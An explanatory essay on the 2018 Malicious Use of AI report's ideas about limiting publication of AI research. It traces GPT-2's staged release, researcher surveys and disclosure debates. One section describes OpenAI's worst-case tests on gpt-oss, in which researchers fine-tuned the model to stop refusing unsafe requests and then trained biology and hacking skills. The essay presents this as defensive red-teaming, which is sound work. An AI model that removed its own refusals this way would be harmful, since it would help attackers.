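# The 2018 Malicious Use of AI Report's Recommendations on Publishing AI Research

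## The 2018 report and its argument about open research

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report of about 100 pages on how people might use AI to do deliberate harm. It covered digital, physical and political attacks, such as automated hacking, drones carrying explosives and forged video. The researchers also asked whether people working on AI should sometimes delay publishing a finding, share it only with selected people, or withhold it altogether. This discussion took up only a few pages and some notes in an appendix, but it concerned a common practice in the field, where researchers put most of their results online for anyone to use.

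Much of the report's argument relies on two terms, "malicious use" and "dual-use technology". The report defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. This excludes accidents and unintended harms such as mass unemployment. A dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military purposes or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. The report covers only technology that already existed in 2018, at least as a demonstration, or that looked plausible within five years.

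### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop. Both institutes studied large-scale threats to humanity. The 36 listed participants included security engineers, lawyers, philosophers and AI researchers, some of them from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft Research. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

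The first day consisted of background talks and breakout sessions, first on threats and then on defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which measures looked useful and tractable. The vote set the focus of the report, which took most of the following year to write. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors sent a draft to all attendees and to other experts.

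Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions among the authors' affiliations. Most were universities and think tanks. Three authors worked at OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, including Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. No author listed Google or DeepMind as an affiliation, although three DeepMind staff had attended the workshop. The authors warned that not every participant endorsed the findings and that they themselves still disagreed about a good deal.

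### How open the field was

In 2018, machine-learning researchers posted much of their new work online, often with the source code. Open papers let other groups build on a result, made collaboration easier and helped turn theory into applications quickly. Researchers also defended the practice when someone threatened it. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, pointed to the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which planned to charge for access, and to the leading conferences that were starting to demand code and datasets from authors.

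Brundage and colleagues presented openness as a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of a program that a person can read but a computer cannot run), to source code, trained models and tutorials. A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model without repeating the training. The more a research group releases, the less skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result. Withholding material therefore slows students and start-ups as well as attackers.

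Few groups were fully open even then. Many released code but left out the hyperparameters, the settings that make a training run work, or did not disclose one component of the system that prepares the data. A year later, Whittlestone and Ovadya also observed that researchers rarely published everything needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Researchers were therefore already choosing how much to share, though seldom for security reasons.

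### The argument for sharing less

The case for rethinking these habits starts from dual use. A program that searches software for flaws helps both the engineer who wants to repair them and the attacker who wants to exploit them. A drone that delivers parcels is not very different from one that delivers a bomb. Brundage and colleagues concluded that AI researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that someone could use for harm, because so many tasks worth automating are themselves dual-use.

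Automation changes who can attack and how often. In spear phishing, a criminal writes to a chosen victim while posing as a friend or colleague. The research that makes the message convincing takes skilled labour, which limits the number of victims. If software does the research and the writing, more people can run such attacks, and they can target people who were not worth the effort before.

The remaining premise is that AI spreads easily. Powerful computers and drones cost money, but software and scientific findings are much easier to get, and in 2018 other groups were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. Together, the premises imply that publishing every new capability by default "increases the power of tools available to malicious actors". The authors therefore ask whether it might be right to "abstain from or merely delay publishing" some findings for security reasons,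 much as security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the developer has had a chance to fix it.

The ease with which AI spreads is part of the case for limiting publication, but it also makes limits less effective. If a competent stranger can rebuild a system from a paper in two weeks, they may well manage it in a few months without the paper. The report acknowledged that limiting the diffusion of AI would probably be difficult, and that efforts relying solely on restricting code were "unlikely to succeed fully", since some people would not comply and well-funded actors could steal what they wanted. It was more optimistic about less capable attackers, whom a mix of better-secured systems, careful disclosure and forewarned policymakers might hold off. The argument is therefore a decent one for delaying attackers and making their work harder, but it offers little reason to expect that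 secrecy would keep a capability from a determined state.

### Recommendations and open questions

The report makes four high-level recommendations, none of which mentions publication. Brundage and colleagues asked policymakers to work closely with technical researchers and to avoid measures that impede research unless the benefits are proportionate. They asked AI researchers to take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, to let it influence what they study, and to contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. They wanted AI researchers to adopt best practices from fields with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security. They also wanted more groups to join the discussion, including civil society, businesses, ethicists and the general public.

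The report covers openness below its high-level recommendations, as the second of four "priority research areas". The others are learning from the cybersecurity community, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and technological and policy solutions. Under openness, the report lists four things to investigate: assessing the risks of a result before publishing it, letting people use a capability through a central provider, sharing sensitive results among trusted organisations, and borrowing norms from other dual-use technologies. It phrases nearly all of this as questions, including whether risk assessment would be premature in 2018. Its stated aim is to foster discussion "rather than propose a specific solution".

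The authors used a firmer tone elsewhere in the report. In the executive summary, they wrote of "the need to reimagine norms and institutions around the openness of research". In their closing analysis, they called for experiments with new openness models, where appropriate, and listed risk assessment before publication among the practices that would be "vital". Someone who read only the summary could easily have mistaken the questions for proposals.

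The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence also set conditions on any move away from openness. Restrictive policies should be sensitive to the benefits of open research, which it called clear and well recognised. Anyone who introduced a new restriction should do so transparently and state the reasons in public, so that outsiders could judge them. Nobody should use fears of misuse as an excuse to withhold more than security requires, for instance to protect corporate competitiveness. This was already a risk because, according to the report, AI researchers who withheld results in 2018 usually did so for reasons of intellectual property, such as to stop a rival from publishing first.

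### Reception

Some coverage turned the report's open question about secrecy into a claim. MIT Technology Review, as extracted in Slashdot's *AI Experts Say Some Advances Should Be Kept Secret*, said that some AI research "may need to be kept secret" and explained that the authors wanted researchers to explore restrictions. Slashdot's headline changed "may need to" to "should". Other accounts gave secrecy much less space. Simonite's (2018) Wired article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, stressed the moral burden on people who build AI. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, listed "exploring different models of openness" alongside several other interventions.

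Critics mostly responded to the firmer version. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, told the E-Commerce Times that the openness ideas "could slow down AI development" and would abandon a model of innovation that had served technology well. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* objected that restricted access would not stop bad actors and might hamper people with good purposes. It also relayed analyst Jon Collins's complaint that the authors had said little about how likely their scenarios were. That complaint has some force, because withholding research means accepting a definite loss to avoid a possible harm, and that decision is hard to make well without some estimate of the harm.

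The organisations behind the report also differed in emphasis. A staff member of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, co-wrote the report, and EFF helped release it. EFF's accompanying note concerns the insecurity of present-day computers, which makes them a poor platform for high-stakes AI, and does not mention limits on publication. By contrast, OpenAI's announcement, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), described risk assessment before publication and selective sharing as "potential solutions".

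In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. It was then publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Given the dates, the clause about reduced publishing more likely shares an origin with the February report than results from it. OpenAI said it had refined the strategy in the Charter over two years, and its staff were helping to write the report during the second.

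### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute stopped being hypothetical in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. Later that year, with the field divided, Whittlestone and Ovadya tried to work out what people disagreed about. They began with the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of principles for responsible AI. One principle recommends restricting public access when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. Another requires AI research to "remain open and accessible to all". People can endorse both principles and still not know what to do with a particular paper.

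A few people value openness for its own sake and will reject any restriction. Whittlestone and Ovadya supposed that for most people the disagreement comes from more specific beliefs, and they identified three kinds.

One question is how large the risks of publishing and withholding AI research are. Publishing it can help criminals, while withholding it can leave control of AI with a few rich laboratories and countries. Someone who fears the second outcome more will oppose restriction, even if they take misuse seriously.

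People also differ over whether restriction works. If the motive to build something is strong enough, another group will probably build it and release it anyway, which was roughly Futurism's point. Others reply that a delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time. The answer should vary from case to case, since it depends partly on how fast others can catch up and whether anyone is preparing a defence.

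The third kind of belief is about future needs. A person might think the systems of 2019 were harmless enough and still want the field to practise restraint on them, so that working procedures exist before more dangerous systems arrive. Someone who expects such systems to be a long way off will see less reason to practise now.

Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that a laboratory could decide separately what to release, when, and to whom, rather than only whether to publish. They put more weight on who makes the decision. They argued that established procedures and institutions could give a restriction legitimacy and keep laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for "simply keeping research advances to themselves". Brundage and colleagues had given the same warning a year earlier, but had relied on laboratories to explain themselves in public.

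### Commercial secrecy

Leading laboratories have since become more secretive, and the reasons on record are largely commercial. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publication. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers had freely published the transformer, the design underlying current language models, in 2017. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers in the newspaper's report also said that the laboratory had held back work in which Google's own models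 performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, conceded in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) that because of commercial pressure, some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he said was a shame but understandable.

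The pattern extends well beyond one company. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues searched for papers from all 317 AI companies that had reached a private valuation above $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. 许 (2026) reported in a Chinese science newspaper article, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, that more than half had never had a paper or preprint with a first or corresponding author from the company. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where many companies now announce their work, so it understates how much they disclose. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the newspaper that AI companies often don't publish because they usually gain little from disclosure, whereas a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent.

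Brundage and colleagues worried in 2018 that companies would present commercial secrecy as caution. In the accounts of DeepMind, competition was reason enough for secrecy, and the company did not claim to be acting out of caution. But DeepMind fell short of the 2018 conditions on openness about the rules themselves, since the public learned of the embargo from staff who spoke to a newspaper.

Safety concerns and trade secrets are hard to separate when outsiders examine a company's models. In September 2026 Amodei said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Another person,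 who knew of the laboratories' past dealings, told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Here commercial secrecy can hide evidence of danger, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2018 authors feared. Readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or a competitor unless the company gives its reasons.

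## Assessing risk before publication

In an appendix to the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues defined pre-publication risk assessment as analysing the risks of a capability "if it became widely available", then deciding on that basis whether to publish it and how much to reveal. They suggested starting in a few "technical areas of special concern", such as digital security and adversarial machine learning (the study of how to fool AI systems).

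After assessing the risk, researchers can choose how much to publish. The 2018 report's scale of openness runs from a vague description of the work to a trained model with tutorials. Publishing less hinders both attackers and legitimate users. Brundage and colleagues suspected that a single scale was too simple. A group can, for instance, release a trained model but withhold the data used to train it.

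The report's worked example was software that imitates a chosen person's voice, which a company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer as a service. A criminal could use it to phone an employee in their boss's voice or to forge a politician's remarks, but a security consultant could use it to test whether a bank's staff would fall for such a call. Brundage and colleagues thought full publication might be too risky, though they saw some value in openness for security testing. One compromise would be to describe the method but withhold the trained model. Fraudsters would then have to collect recordings and train a model themselves, but so would security consultants. If a company sells the capability anyway, withholding a paper does little, and the company's conditions of use matter more.

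Waiting can also lose researchers scientific credit, which usually goes to whoever publishes first. Brundage and colleagues therefore imagined coordinating institutions that would hold back a paper until there were suitable safeguards or a secure way to deploy the result, while preserving its authors' claim to priority. They thought the field would need such institutions only if restriction became common. In biotechnology, where researchers restrict very few papers, the loss of openness might not matter much.

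*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also says that assessing risk before publication might be premature until critical systems make more use of AI and researchers know better which work matters for security. It raises the questions of what kinds of assessment researchers would accept and whether anyone can tell in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities are likely to be abused.

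### GPT-2

A year later OpenAI had to make such a prediction. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that continues a piece of text by predicting one word at a time. OpenAI had trained the model on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time. Three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had also co-written the 2018 report: Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and its first author, Miles Brundage, who had since joined OpenAI.

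OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It cited its Charter, in which it had said it expected to publish less for safety reasons. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but expected the restriction to limit how many did so at first and to leave time for discussion.

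GPT-2 was an awkward first case because it fell outside both areas that Brundage and colleagues had suggested. The possible misuses of a general text generator are also much harder to list than those of a voice imitator. There was no coordinating institution, so OpenAI assessed its own model.

The next day Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, estimated what it would cost someone else to build GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He started from its predecessor, which was a tenth of the size and had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 should therefore need about 80 processors for a month. A rented server with eight of them cost $7.34 an hour, or roughly $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost about $50,000. Trial and error might double that. A group willing to wait ten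 months could instead buy eight processors and train the model for around $20,000.

These sums gave Howard reasons both for and against withholding the model. He expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months to replicate it, which gave everyone time to prepare, and he did not want AI researchers to make a habit of releasing threats without warning. But he thought the most serious danger came from people who could afford $100,000, such as a foreign government trying to swing an election. The restriction would barely hinder them, but it kept the model from small organisations that might use it to detect and counter disinformation. Asked whether OpenAI should release the model, he said he did not know.

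### The staged release

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced a "staged release", publishing a family of models gradually and studying the effects between stages. The models differed in their number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably. OpenAI later said its original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error", so early accounts of GPT-2 give slightly different sizes.

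| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Figure in early posts | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | Template agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector and notes on the model's known problems |

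For the May decision, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each model size and how much human help this took. It also weighed the demand for beneficial uses, signs of misuse, the opinions of outside experts, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It said it remained uncertain about some of these factors and gave no weights or thresholds. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's account of the whole process, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) conceded that weighing harms against benefits before publication had been difficult and called for "principled decision-making frameworks".

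Four research partners received early access to the larger models after long negotiations over the terms. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the output. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognise the text as machine-generated.

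Cornell's survey participants gave the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI was more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a small specialised collection of texts, and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, though OpenAI had said in August that a detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time in practice. It released the full model anyway, partly so that others could work on detection.

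By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish a similar model that month, partly to show that it could be done. This was about six months after OpenAI's announcement, well beyond Howard's minimum of a couple of months. Some other laboratories followed OpenAI's example, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which released their news-writing model Grover in stages.

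OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, 2019). Other groups had already released larger language models by then, so the last months of the delay mostly served OpenAI's stated reason for keeping to its schedule, which was to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

### Whether the delay helped

To look for misuse, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill, from curious or ideologically motivated amateurs, through programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as those that work for states. They monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse, and a few explicit plans, but no direct misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. The participants understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined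 by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest it then had to monitor.

OpenAI's observations do not establish that the delay worked, because several explanations fit them. The delay may have kept the full model from people who would have abused it. Or the model may have been of little use to them, since Solaiman and colleagues found that a language model still needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages. Some people may also have misused it where OpenAI could not see. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2019 if OpenAI had released everything in February. And for most of the monitoring period the public had only the smaller models, so OpenAI could learn little from the forums about what people would do with the largest.

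The monitoring was weakest for state-backed groups, which posed the greatest danger. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups are very hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. They expected the staged release to affect mainly abusers with low or middling skills, who turned out to be less of an immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. This suggests that the delay did little for security, although it gave researchers time to study the models and practise handling a release.

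Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted in *GPT-2 five years later*. He wrote that well-founded predictions about AI tend to come true eventually, but that people have been bad at predicting when, at what scale and how severely. He worried that GPT-2's novelty had clouded its makers' understanding of it. Willison added that anyone could now train a "GPT-2 class" model for around $20, though he did not specify which size. Both comments bear on the 2018 doubt about prematurity. OpenAI's assessors had named plausible misuses of language models, but they had much less idea whether GPT-2 was good enough for them.

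### What researchers would accept

While OpenAI was preparing the final release, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers on the 2018 report's question about acceptable forms of assessment (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

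Most respondents (59%) agreed that machine-learning institutions should practise pre-publication review, although only 20% agreed strongly. In the question, such review meant a strong norm or policy of holding "informed, substantive, and serious" discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. Respondents were not asked whether anyone should have the power to stop a paper. The result therefore shows support for discussing risks before publication, and some who agreed might well have objected to what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

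Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each respondent rated three of seven items, choosing among six answers that ranged from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". While 84% said a high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, only 22% said this of the trained model. Most respondents thought researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share their code, data and models. Academics and industry researchers did not differ significantly. Support for openness was strongest for the material that helps an attacker least, which leaves room for the partial publication that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

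Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records. The survey may also underrepresent engineers who build products and seldom publish at these conferences. Respondents more familiar with AI safety were more likely to support review, so a different mix of respondents could have changed the 59% figure. NeurIPS tried a version of the idea in 2020, when it required authors to submit statements on the impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds after ethics advisers had reviewed them.

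### Worst-case tests before releasing weights

By 2025 OpenAI was assessing a far more capable model, and this time OpenAI itself simulated the attacker. In August it released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights anyone could download. A developer using a staged release can stop between models but cannot recall one it has already released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once people have the weights, they can copy, alter and redistribute the model without the developer's knowledge.

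Developers of other open-weight models had been estimating harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests the released version, which a determined attacker will change. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" level of danger in biology or cybersecurity, as defined in OpenAI's safety framework. It also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

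Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Some of these questions required it to find errors that they had planted in laboratory protocols with another model's help. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

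The biology training was partly successful. On the team's own tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The model stayed below o3, and neither model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level puzzles. That might suit someone searching code in private, but it would probably deter an intruder trying to avoid detection.

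OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open models already offered. They also assessed their own paper, and so described the malicious training only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

The team gave gpt-oss extra training and tools but tested other open models largely as released, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead and erred on the side of caution. The estimate of what an attacker could achieve is less reliable. The training data were limited, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the tools were simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. Most of the tests also measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

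Comparing a model with its rivals has another drawback, which Wallace and colleagues raised themselves. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small added risk while the total rises to a level nobody would have approved in one step. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in 2019, when the full GPT-2 seemed barely more credible than the version already released. Wallace and colleagues therefore wanted developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

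In 2026 developers were increasingly expected to run this kind of test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also recommends testing other ways to alter a model, such as merging it with another model or editing its weights directly. Wallace and colleagues had relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. However, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously when attackers can tamper with it. A developer who runs such tests learns how dangerous its own staff could make the model with the methods they tried, but has to guess how much more dangerous someone else could make it.

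## Lessons from computer security and other dual-use fields

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, following a computer security practice called red teaming. In red teaming, outside experts or an organisation's own staff attack its systems, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a "blue team" responds to the attacks. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to use red teaming extensively, and participants in the 2017 workshop thought it clearly valuable. Many of the attacks that worried them were still hypothetical, and an exercise could show how much skill an attack took and how well it worked in practice.

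A successful red team also learns how to carry out an attack. Brundage and colleagues asked how it could share its findings with other vulnerable organisations without informing criminals too. Computer security had conventions for this, at least for flaws in software, and AI researchers soon began to argue about whether those conventions suited their own work.

### Warning the people who can fix a flaw

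A zero-day is a software flaw that nobody has made public, so defenders have had zero days to prepare for an attack that uses it. Researchers who find one commonly tell the software's maker first and agree on how long to wait before publishing, so that the maker can write a patch to remove the flaw. This practice, called responsible disclosure, often also protects the researchers from legal action by the company. Many publish a proof of concept that demonstrates the flaw rather than a fully working exploit. Some companies pay bounties to people who report flaws privately. Brundage and colleagues asked whether governments or charities might fund bounties where the maker would not or could not pay, as with popular open-source machine-learning software.

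Brundage and colleagues were less sure what "patching" an AI system would mean. Attackers can fool such a system with specially altered inputs, called adversarial examples, or corrupt the data it learns from. The weakness lies in what the model has learned, and a programmer can seldom remove it by correcting a line of code. Making a model harder to fool may also make it less accurate or more expensive to run. They asked whom to warn about such a weakness and how much notice those people would need. They also asked whether people should presume that AI systems are vulnerable until proven secure, in which case private warnings might be unnecessary.

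Responsible disclosure suits attacks on an AI system better than attacks that use one. The maker of an image classifier can be warned of a flaw and try to retrain it, but there is no equivalent fix for everyone who might believe a forged voice on the telephone. AI researchers still borrowed the language of computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noted that OpenAI had described the staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and that its critics also took their arguments from that field.

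### Precedents from biology and cryptography

Biologists had also long argued about how to handle dangerous knowledge. In gain-of-function research, they make organisms more dangerous to understand certain threats better. In 2012, for example, two teams published work on making bird flu spread between ferrets, after months of dispute over whether to print the methods. Brundage and colleagues called the biosecurity debate about disclosure a model of the "healthy and necessary" discussion they wanted in AI, but they did not say which side was right.

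An older precedent is the 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Biologists had voluntarily paused some of these experiments the year before. At Asilomar they agreed to resume most of them, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones. AI researchers met in the same place in 2017, and Brundage and colleagues cited the resulting Asilomar AI Principles as an example of ethical standards for the field. But the 1975 meeting is a better precedent for restraint in research than in publishing. Its precautions were meant to keep organisms inside laboratories, and an algorithm can't be contained once a laboratory has shared it.

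Brundage and colleagues treated cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, as a cautionary example for AI. Both consist largely of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments had tried to restrict the spread of cryptography through export controls such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among states on trade in arms and dual-use goods. In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs but ultimately failed, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from December 2026. Because of the similarities, Brundage and colleagues expected that governments might try the same controls on AI. They warned that this might be a mistake, and that anyone who tried it should proceed with great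 care.

### The case for giving defenders the tools

In 2019 several researchers cited computer security in arguing for publishing language models. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and his team designed the model Grover to generate fake news so that they could study the threat. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe and in his own writing, Zellers argued that malicious people would easily build such a model themselves, that defenders need to know the attack, and that secrecy is poor protection. During Grover's staged release, his team gave the larger models to researchers who asked by email.

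Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying that language models were not dangerous. When he published his own team's model in full, he accepted that there were dangers but thought they were a reason for more openness. He argued that researchers need access to the tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them.

Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, wanted to show that withholding part of a model was futile because an attacker could rebuild it. He also compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the disclosure of software flaws, where researchers often wait only about a month. But that wait is short because a software company can usually write a patch in a few weeks, after which continued secrecy does little good. If nobody is writing a patch, or nobody could, that timetable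 is no guide to how long to wait.

Zellers thought the decision to release a potentially dangerous model should not be left to each team alone. *Why We Released Grover* (Zellers, 2019) sketches a procedure in which other researchers would study code from a smaller version and reviewers could vote on whether to release the trained model. Zellers admitted the idea had problems to resolve, but he considered the alternatives unsustainable.

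### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford, tried to establish when the arguments from computer security hold. Dafoe had co-written the 2018 report. They asked whether publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers more than defenders, and called this the offense-defense balance of knowledge. They left out the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a finding that publication harms security would not be enough to justify withholding the research.

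| Factor | Favours publishing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' access without publication | They would soon discover it themselves | Few people outside the research field could discover it |
| Attackers' ability to use it | They would need much more skill, money or equipment | The publication contains nearly all they need |
| Defenders' existing knowledge | They do not know about the weakness | They know already or could easily work it out |
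| Existence of a fix | A small change removes the weakness | No effective defence exists |
| Spread of the fix | One company can apply it for everyone | Many people must change their equipment or habits |

Attackers gain most from a publication if they are capable enough to apply it but not capable enough to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it varies with what researchers release. A new scientific idea helps skilled groups that were not quite able to come up with it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper, and model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model. Some defensive work also helps attackers. For instance, attackers who obtain a program that detects machine-written text can use it to practise evading detection.

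Publishing a software flaw is often good for security, provided that the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Software flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find them unaided. A patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to most users.

The same habits of disclosure worked badly in 2003, when a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy except giving up master keys. Owners would have had to change the locks in every affected building, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Nuclear engineering is even less like software, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a stronger bunker.

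Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to resemble the locks more than the software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Warning the public that voices and texts may be fake can also make people distrust genuine ones.

Software that detects AI-generated content might help, as Socher and Zellers hoped. But when Grover's makers used their detector to filter Grover's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. Even a good detector of artificial voices might require someone to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

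Defenders also do not always depend on publication. On a platform such as Facebook, the main defender is a large company whose many AI researchers are more likely than most attackers to make the discovery themselves. Some state attackers could probably make it too, but Shevlane and Dafoe warned against considering only the most capable attackers. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

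That conclusion is plausible for AI that imitates people, which most of their examples involved. It is less convincing for AI that searches for bugs, because the bugs it finds are ordinary software flaws that developers can patch as usual. The framework is therefore more useful for sorting cases than for judging AI research as a whole, and Shevlane and Dafoe expected the balance to vary within the field.

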